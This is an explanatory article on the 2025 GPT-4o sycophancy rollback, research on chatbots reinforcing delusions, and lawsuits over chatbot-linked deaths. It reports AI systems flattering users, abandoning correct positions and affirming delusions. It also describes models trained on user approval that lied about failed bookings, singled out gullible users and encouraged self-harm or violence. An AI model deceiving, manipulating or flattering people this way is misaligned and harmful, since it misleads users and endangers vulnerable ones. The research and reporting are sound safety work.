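# The GPT-4o rollback, the chatbot lawsuits and the dispute over misalignment in deployed AI

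## How the April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI introduced in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. OpenAI released an update to the model in late April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Around the same time, the press reported that people had developed delusions during heavy chatbot use, and plaintiffs filed lawsuits over deaths, first against the companion service Character.AI and then against OpenAI.

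Commentators disagree about whether these events are a case of misaligned AI already at work on a mass scale or of a company shipping a bad product. Much of the argument depends on how the update came about, and the main evidence for that is two accounts OpenAI published within a week of withdrawing it.

### Training, testing and the terms for them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with the user ahead of truth or the user's interests. Praising a weak essay is a mild case. A model is also sycophantic if it drops a correct answer because the user objects, or tells someone that a reckless plan is brave.

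The tendency has much to do with how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI then trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers from people or existing models, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ratings reflect what people prefer.

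Each score used in training is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Each signal has a weight, and the weights matter as much as the signals because they determine which answer scores higher overall when two signals rank answers differently.

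Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. After a release, it can still change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Misalignment means a trained system's tendency to act against what it was intended to do, and people disagree about whose intentions count.

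### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to soften the worst of the behaviour quickly. On Monday 28 April they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The prompt change could only be a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on a later model, acknowledges that system prompts are easy to edit but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

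The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was online by 30 April. It attributed the problem to adjustments meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive. OpenAI wrote that in making them it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

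The second postmortem, published on 2 May, was far more specific. It gave the dates, described the training, named the new reward signal and disclosed that some of OpenAI's own testers had been uneasy about the model before launch. In the first post, OpenAI had described sycophantic conversations as uncomfortable, unsettling and a possible cause of distress, but it now treated them as a safety concern that touched on mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

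### How user approval outweighed the other signals

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, a revised memory feature (which carries information about a user from one chat to the next) and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped push the model towards sycophancy once they were combined.

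OpenAI's postmortem focuses mostly on one change, a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and the company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

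An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. A candid answer points the flaw out, and a flattering one praises the plan. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. User approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the combined scores are:

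- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.3*w* exceeds 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which happens when *w*, the weight on approval, is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. With a weight of 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.72 to 0.66 and training pushes the model towards candour. With 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.64 and training pushes the model towards flattery, even though both signals score each answer as they did before.

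The same arithmetic shows how changes that each pass on their own can fail when combined. Suppose one change moves 20% of the weight to approval, and another moves 15% to a second signal that happens to score these two answers the same way approval does. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Together they move 35% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins, 0.705 to 0.66.

It is hard to say how closely this resembles the real case, because OpenAI's post does not give the weights or describe the primary signal. The company also did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, which is the usual way to find out which of several causes was responsible. The thumbs-up signal is therefore the most likely cause according to the company's early account, but how much it contributed is unknown.

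### Why the review let it through

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before launch, and none stopped the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations that informed the launch decision tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process.

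The safety evaluations, which can block a launch, focused on harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. These tests would mostly miss a model that agrees too readily with well-meaning users, unless the conversation turned to one of those subjects.

Users who tried the new version in the small A/B test seemed to like it, but this result was a very poor check on sycophancy. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter for approval would be expected to do well.

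OpenAI also ran spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge how it behaves. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester explicitly flagged it in this version, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A few did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable metrics than to these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

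The second postmortem commits the company to a series of changes:

- to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination (the invention of facts) and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- to add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- to give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
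- to run, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch;
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to measure better how well models follow the Model Spec;
- to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

In its first postmortem, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. Offering that choice could work against reducing sycophancy, since users can pick the most agreeable personality.

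### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Researchers had described the danger of training on user approval five months before OpenAI ran into it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what they would learn. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

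The researchers built four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for support. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views.

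Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The therapist encouraged violence and substance abuse. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and the political chatbot agreed with users' views, however extreme. Larger models, from Google's Gemma-2 family, developed the same problems.

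In these first runs every user was willing to reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. In one, background details suggested that the users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it high ratings for endorsing a harmful wish. Users in the other group seemed independent and did not reward such endorsements. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from the context and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A further test indicated that the model did not need to be told outright that a user was gullible.

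This matters for OpenAI's review of the update because A/B tests report averages, and a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty will look fine on average. In the experiment, scores on published sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed after the harmful training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, and benchmark scores improved, but the harmful behaviour mostly persisted. They also had a second model filter out problematic conversations before each round of training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

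No real person took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward the wrong things. The experiment also used user ratings as the main source of reward, whereas OpenAI mixed them with other signals. It therefore shows the direction in which user approval can push a model when nothing counteracts it, but not how far GPT-4o moved. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o picked out vulnerable users as these models did. OpenAI evidently took an interest in the work, since its list of contributors to GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, includes both lead authors, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll.

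Evidence that people reward flattery came later. In March 2026 a Stanford team that included Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky published a study in *Science* of 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. According to Lee (2026) in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, the models approved of what users had done 49 percentage points more often than human respondents, who approved in 39% of cases. In the team's subsequent experiments with 2,405 people, those who had talked to a flattering AI trusted it more and were keener to use it again, which a thumbs-up button or a usage count would record as success.

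### Sycophancy since the rollback

GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke flattery. The system card lists scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early A/B tests on real traffic, OpenAI found 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users.

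These comparisons use the GPT-4o of summer 2025 as their baseline. OpenAI's table has no score for the withdrawn April version, so the figures cannot show how much worse that version was. They do show that the rollback removed an unusually bad case but left a good deal of ordinary sycophancy in place. The improvement warrants some caution because OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. If the later test used a similar scoring method, part of the gain may come from the model learning to avoid what that method penalizes. The results from real traffic are more reassuring on this point, although OpenAI produced those as well.

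Some users did not welcome the change. OpenAI conceded at the launch that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company made GPT-5 warmer after people complained that it felt cold, adding more phrases such as "good question", and said that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o, which it had removed when GPT-5 came out, after some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move their work.

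The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and control over style that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite sycophancy, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that was harming others. The AI news site The Decoder calculated that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and counted more than 20,000 signatures on petitions against the decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that outside developers could still build on the model through the company's programming interface.

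Measurements from 2026 show mixed results for later models. Anthropic, a rival developer, reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in its Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, while discouraging or moralising "wet blanket" replies had become slightly more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which Astra's replies broke company policy less often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests cover the conversations that caused most concern in 2025, but they measure compliance with policy and would miss much everyday flattery. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian magazine report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers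 first described them, but three had grown worse, including the habit of agreeing with the user.

The most detailed independent test is from September 2026. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, put eight current models through ten-message conversations with a simulated user who insisted, pleaded or changed approach in response to the model. An automated judge marked a conversation as a failure if the model yielded without good reason or gave excessive praise at any point. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of conversations.

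Those percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's 14.5% because the prompts and scoring differ. The researchers also deliberately chose hard scenarios, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter flattery. They are more useful for comparing models and for showing when failures occur. Most failures (94%) came after the model's first reply, so a test that scores one answer to one question would miss nearly all of them. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user kept pushing.

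Pulipaka and colleagues also found that a plain instruction to put accuracy first cut Astra's failure rate to 3.1% but made responses colder. In separate scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledged what the user was going through, Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, lowered Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% without making its responses colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules.

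## What is known about "AI psychosis" and harm to users

A model that abandons its objections when a user persists is especially dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality. In 2025 journalists began using the label "AI psychosis" for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. A delusion is a belief held firmly despite evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

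No diagnostic manual lists AI psychosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) weigh whether one should. Recognition would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and give researchers a common standard for counting cases. But most of the evidence is press stories and single case reports, and existing diagnoses may already cover a psychosis that chatbot use triggers or prolongs. The name also implies a cause that nobody has established, and it may not describe the symptoms well, since the reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little disorganised thought. Some researchers therefore prefer "AI-associated delusions".

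Three kinds of belief recur in the reports. Some people become convinced that they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths about reality. Others believe that the chatbot is conscious or a god, and others that it loves them back. Most cases begin with ordinary use and develop gradually. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin points out in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that people have long had similar delusions about technology, such as radios that listen to them and satellites that spy on them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers users and agrees with them.

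### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT a harmless question about mathematics. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam and a force-field vest. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* analysed the conversation in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). Brooks had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. According to Fortune (2025), the exchange ran to more than a million words and left him believing that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

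Brooks tried to alert other people and began to doubt ChatGPT's claims when nobody replied. He then took the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually answered that they were not possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the episode was the most traumatic thing in his life and that he had begun to have suicidal thoughts. By his account, he had no history of mental illness. He is now in therapy, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is suing OpenAI.

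When the *New York Times* had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude take over the conversation at various points, both reinforced the delusion much as ChatGPT had. Gemini probably responded differently to Brooks because he had brought it a claim to check, whereas the newspaper gave it a long conversation in which the earlier replies already treated the discovery as real.

The transcript shows that a chatbot endorsed one man's delusion for three weeks. Other evidence is needed to establish how often chatbots do this and whether they make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

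### How chatbots respond to delusions

Researchers usually use simulated users to test whether chatbots reinforce delusions, because it would be unethical to try to draw a real person into one. An early benchmark, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), tested eight models on 16 scenarios based on cases reported in the press. All eight models reinforced delusions to some degree. On average, they offered help, such as a crisis line, in only about 40% of the turns that called for it.

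In a later and longer comparison, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages came from an invented man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His odd experiences grew into psychotic ideas, some about the AI itself. Four psychology students rated every reply on whether the model recognised a possible mental health problem.

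GPT-4o did not raise the possibility that the man was ill until day 22, and it advised him to stop relying on the chatbot on only one day. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never recognised the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recognised it within six days and then told him on most days to step away. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised it in the first or second week but never suggested a break, and offered him their own support instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted too early, treating the man as ill on day three, when his experiences were still mild, and Sterna and colleagues count that as a failure too.

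Each model had only one conversation, and the man followed a fixed script, so nothing the model wrote could change his mind. Rankings also depend on the simulated user's persona. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on one test with an over-eager "seeker" but well with the personas in *AI Induced Psychosis*, a comparison on the Alignment Forum.

Long conversations affect models differently. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how five models responded to a user who believed reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they measured the responses at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk answers and tended to get worse as the conversation grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer answers, and the same history made them more cautious.

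*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs came from these people or their families, many of whom were reached through a support group. They contain 391,562 messages, and 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for the content of messages and had a language model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time.

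More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them the chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages in which either side expressed romantic interest, though this is a correlation and may only mean that attached users talk more.

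Moore and colleagues checked the most serious messages by hand. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 of them. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in a third, although one passage of the paper gives the last figure as 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

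These figures come from conversations that had already gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. They are good evidence of what happens in a delusional spiral, but they don't describe ordinary use.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines logs from 19 users to determine whether the person or the chatbot keeps a delusional spiral going. Users had a strong but brief effect on what the chatbot wrote next. The chatbot's effect on users lasted longer, and the largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This fits the Brooks case, in which Gemini's responses were skeptical of the discovery when Brooks asked about it, but supportive when Gemini continued the conversation in ChatGPT's place.

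OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judged an updated GPT-5 to give 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on what counted as desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-5 also appears in about 12% of the conversations Moore and colleagues collected, and in those conversations it still flattered users and endorsed delusions.

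### How often it happens

Three estimates dominate public discussion, and each counts something different.

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 count users whose messages contain warning signs. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same person can be in more than one group. These figures don't measure whether ChatGPT responded well or whether it affected the person's condition.

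OpenAI's figures also include false alarms, which the company accepts in order to catch enough real cases. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people. Among a million people, it would flag about 1,000 who are well and at most 100 who are ill. OpenAI does not give its detector's error rate, so nobody outside the company can correct the figures for false alarms.

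*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, counted conversations rather than people. It used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", the potential to lead the user to a false picture of reality. This potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe category includes both replies that confirm a delusion and replies that supply fabricated information.

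Sharma and colleagues separately looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations and regard this as a likely minimum, since people do not always come back to tell a chatbot what they did. Even these cases are not diagnoses of psychosis, because a person can act on false information without being psychotic.

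Some accounts of the paper left out this distinction. Futurism presented the one-in-1,300 figure as a measure of how common AI psychosis is. Mike Caulfield, who writes about information literacy, then saw people online taking the paper to mean that one chatbot interaction in 1,500 ends in a psychotic break. He calls this a misconception in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, and the paper's definitions support him, although he had not read the whole paper closely.

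Caulfield's second objection is that software often has to take a user's word. He once described a film scene to an AI tool while watching it on television, and the tool insisted that he was imagining it. A model that challenged every unsupported claim would constantly make this mistake. His point is fair for searches and budgets, but it does little to excuse the severe conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, in which Claude answered stories of surveillance by family members and intelligence services with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

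The same paper adds evidence from real users on the risk of training models on thumbs-up ratings. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The third estimate is the only attempt to count people who became ill. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog without telling them the subject in advance. He asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. He assumed that each reader had about 150 family members, co-workers and close friends, which gives 623,400 people and a rate of roughly one in 8,000. He rounded this to one in 10,000 a year.

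To check the method, Alexander asked how many of the same people were identical twins or had the name Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. He then sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly and that sounded like more than a romance with a chatbot:

| What readers reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic or bipolar illness before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
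| No known risk factor, and odd beliefs without clear psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

Counting only the last group gives about one case per 100,000 people a year. The six cases in that group depend on what a friend or relative knew, and people often hide a psychiatric history. Alexander offers his numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Whether chatbots cause the illness

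ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI's figure of 0.07% equals about 560,000 people a week, and 0.15% equals about 1.2 million.

Pooled studies put the rate of new psychotic disorders at roughly 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, any group of 800 million would have about 216,000 new cases a year even if no one used a chatbot, in addition to the people already ill. The 560,000 is therefore not a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill.

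Judging ChatGPT's effect requires knowing what share of comparable people would show the same signs without using chatbots. If that share were also 0.07%, ChatGPT would have added nothing to the total. If it were 0.05%, 160,000 more users than expected would show the signs, and that excess would need an explanation. OpenAI published no such comparison, and a method based on reading chats cannot produce one for people who do not chat. OpenAI could have compared users before and during the April 2025 update, but its post does not do that either.

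A difference between the groups would not establish the direction of cause, because illness can lead to heavy chatbot use as well as result from it. Someone entering a manic episode, for example, sleeps little and has a lot to say, and a chatbot is available all night.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the medical notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a large centre in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. That is 0.013% of the total and probably an undercount, since clinicians had to ask about AI and record the answer for a case to be found.

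The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients. It seemed to bring on new symptoms in only three, all of whom had been healthy. Of the 28, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 24 had been psychiatric outpatients.

Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The finding does not show that chatbots start such illnesses, because everyone in the comparison had a psychotic disorder. The timing of the cases is also weak evidence. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release, but either the model's sycophancy or growth in the number of people using chatbots could explain this.

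Danish records show a similar pattern. Researchers in Aarhus searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including 11 with delusions. They also found 32 who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition. One of the researchers, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

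Many psychiatrists emphasize this kind of prior vulnerability. Morrin and his co-authors wrote in *Delusions by design?*, a 2025 preprint, that chatbots may amplify delusions, particularly in vulnerable users, but that it was unclear whether they could cause psychosis in anyone else. Their March 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* also focuses on vulnerable people. According to Sim, it warns that chatbots could worsen psychotic symptoms and urges developers to design safeguards with clinicians and users.

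Individual cases show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania it attributes to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice, which worsened the episode but did not start it. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. She did have depression and anxiety, and she was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Stimulants can occasionally cause psychosis.

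Brooks, the three patients in Tennessee and the six people in Alexander's survey are stronger examples for those who think that chatbots can harm people with no known vulnerability. But a clean psychiatric record does not rule out a hidden predisposition, because predisposed people also have no history of psychosis before their first episode. Even if a person was predisposed, the chatbot contributed to the episode if they would have stayed well for years without it.

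Alexander suggests that a chatbot could repeat a person's odd idea back with a little more confidence, which a friend would not do. The person gets excited about the idea and sleeps less, and the lack of sleep makes their thinking worse. In someone prone to mania, this cycle could set off a full episode. The account is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without heavy chatbot use over time and record their risk of psychosis beforehand.

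The Stanford study of flattery in *Science* tested for milder effects in a controlled experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering or a less flattering AI. Participants who received flattery about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted the flattering AI more. Because the assignment was random, the flattery very probably caused these differences. However, the researchers measured attitudes and intentions, and did not test whether anyone became delusional or ill.

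## What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Studies like these estimate how chatbots affect groups of people, whereas a court has to decide whether one company's product harmed one person. No court has yet done so in a case about a death linked to a chatbot. The first lawsuit, against Character.AI, ended in a settlement, and the cases against OpenAI were still unresolved at the start of December 2026. Much of what the public knows about the deaths comes from the companies' replies and from complaints, in which plaintiffs set out what they intend to prove.

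### What a plaintiff must prove

Most of the plaintiffs rely on product liability law. Under its rule of strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The rule generally doesn't cover services, so both sides care a great deal about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. George Mason University (2026) notes that product liability law is well developed and that some would call it "highly punitive".

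A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every copy of the product has it. California courts, which have most of the cases against OpenAI, accept two ways of proving one. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a jury in a case about a sycophantic chatbot would have to weigh the warmth that most users enjoyed against the danger to a few, and consider whether the company could have built a safer model at a reasonable cost.

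Failure to warn is a separate claim. A company can be liable for saying nothing about a risk it knew or should have known about, even if the design was sound. The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference.

To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused harm as a result. Evidence of rushed testing or ignored warnings matters most to this claim, since strict liability does not depend on carelessness.

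All of these claims require the plaintiff to show that causation is more likely than not. In California, the defect or careless act must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's conduct. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant should have foreseen the suicide.

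Statistics alone may not prove that a chatbot harmed a particular plaintiff. Suppose heavy chatbot use raised the yearly rate of some harm from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 people. Of every 15 heavy users who suffered that harm, ten would have suffered it anyway, so any one case would probably not be due to the chatbot. The rate would have to more than double before the chatbot became the more likely cause. American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. Chatbot plaintiffs have an advantage over plaintiffs in those cases because a transcript records exactly what the chatbot said and how the person replied, although it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

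### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and others. She also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned there in 2024.

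In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations. Setzer started using the app in April 2023, when its store rating was for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. Garcia says he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his room and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to his favourite character that he would come home to her. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he died soon afterwards.

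The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, but on 20 May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway heard no evidence on whether the app had caused the death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products, for instance when a mother blamed a violent video game for her son's stabbing. But in a case about a driver allegedly distracted by the ride-hailing company Lyft's app, a Florida court had held that the app was a product because the complaint concerned the app itself and not any idea it conveyed. Conway found both kinds of allegation in Garcia's complaint. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, while the lack of age checks, the lack of any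 way to exclude indecent material and the characters' human mannerisms were design. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from those defects.

Sycophancy is difficult to place on either side of that line. It results from a company's training choices, which look like design, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes. A missing age check is a defect regardless of what the chatbot writes, but a plaintiff has to point to the chatbot's words to show that it flatters people.

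Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But it had mainly compared its chatbots to video games and social media, and in her view it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company relies on an AI model to determine which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

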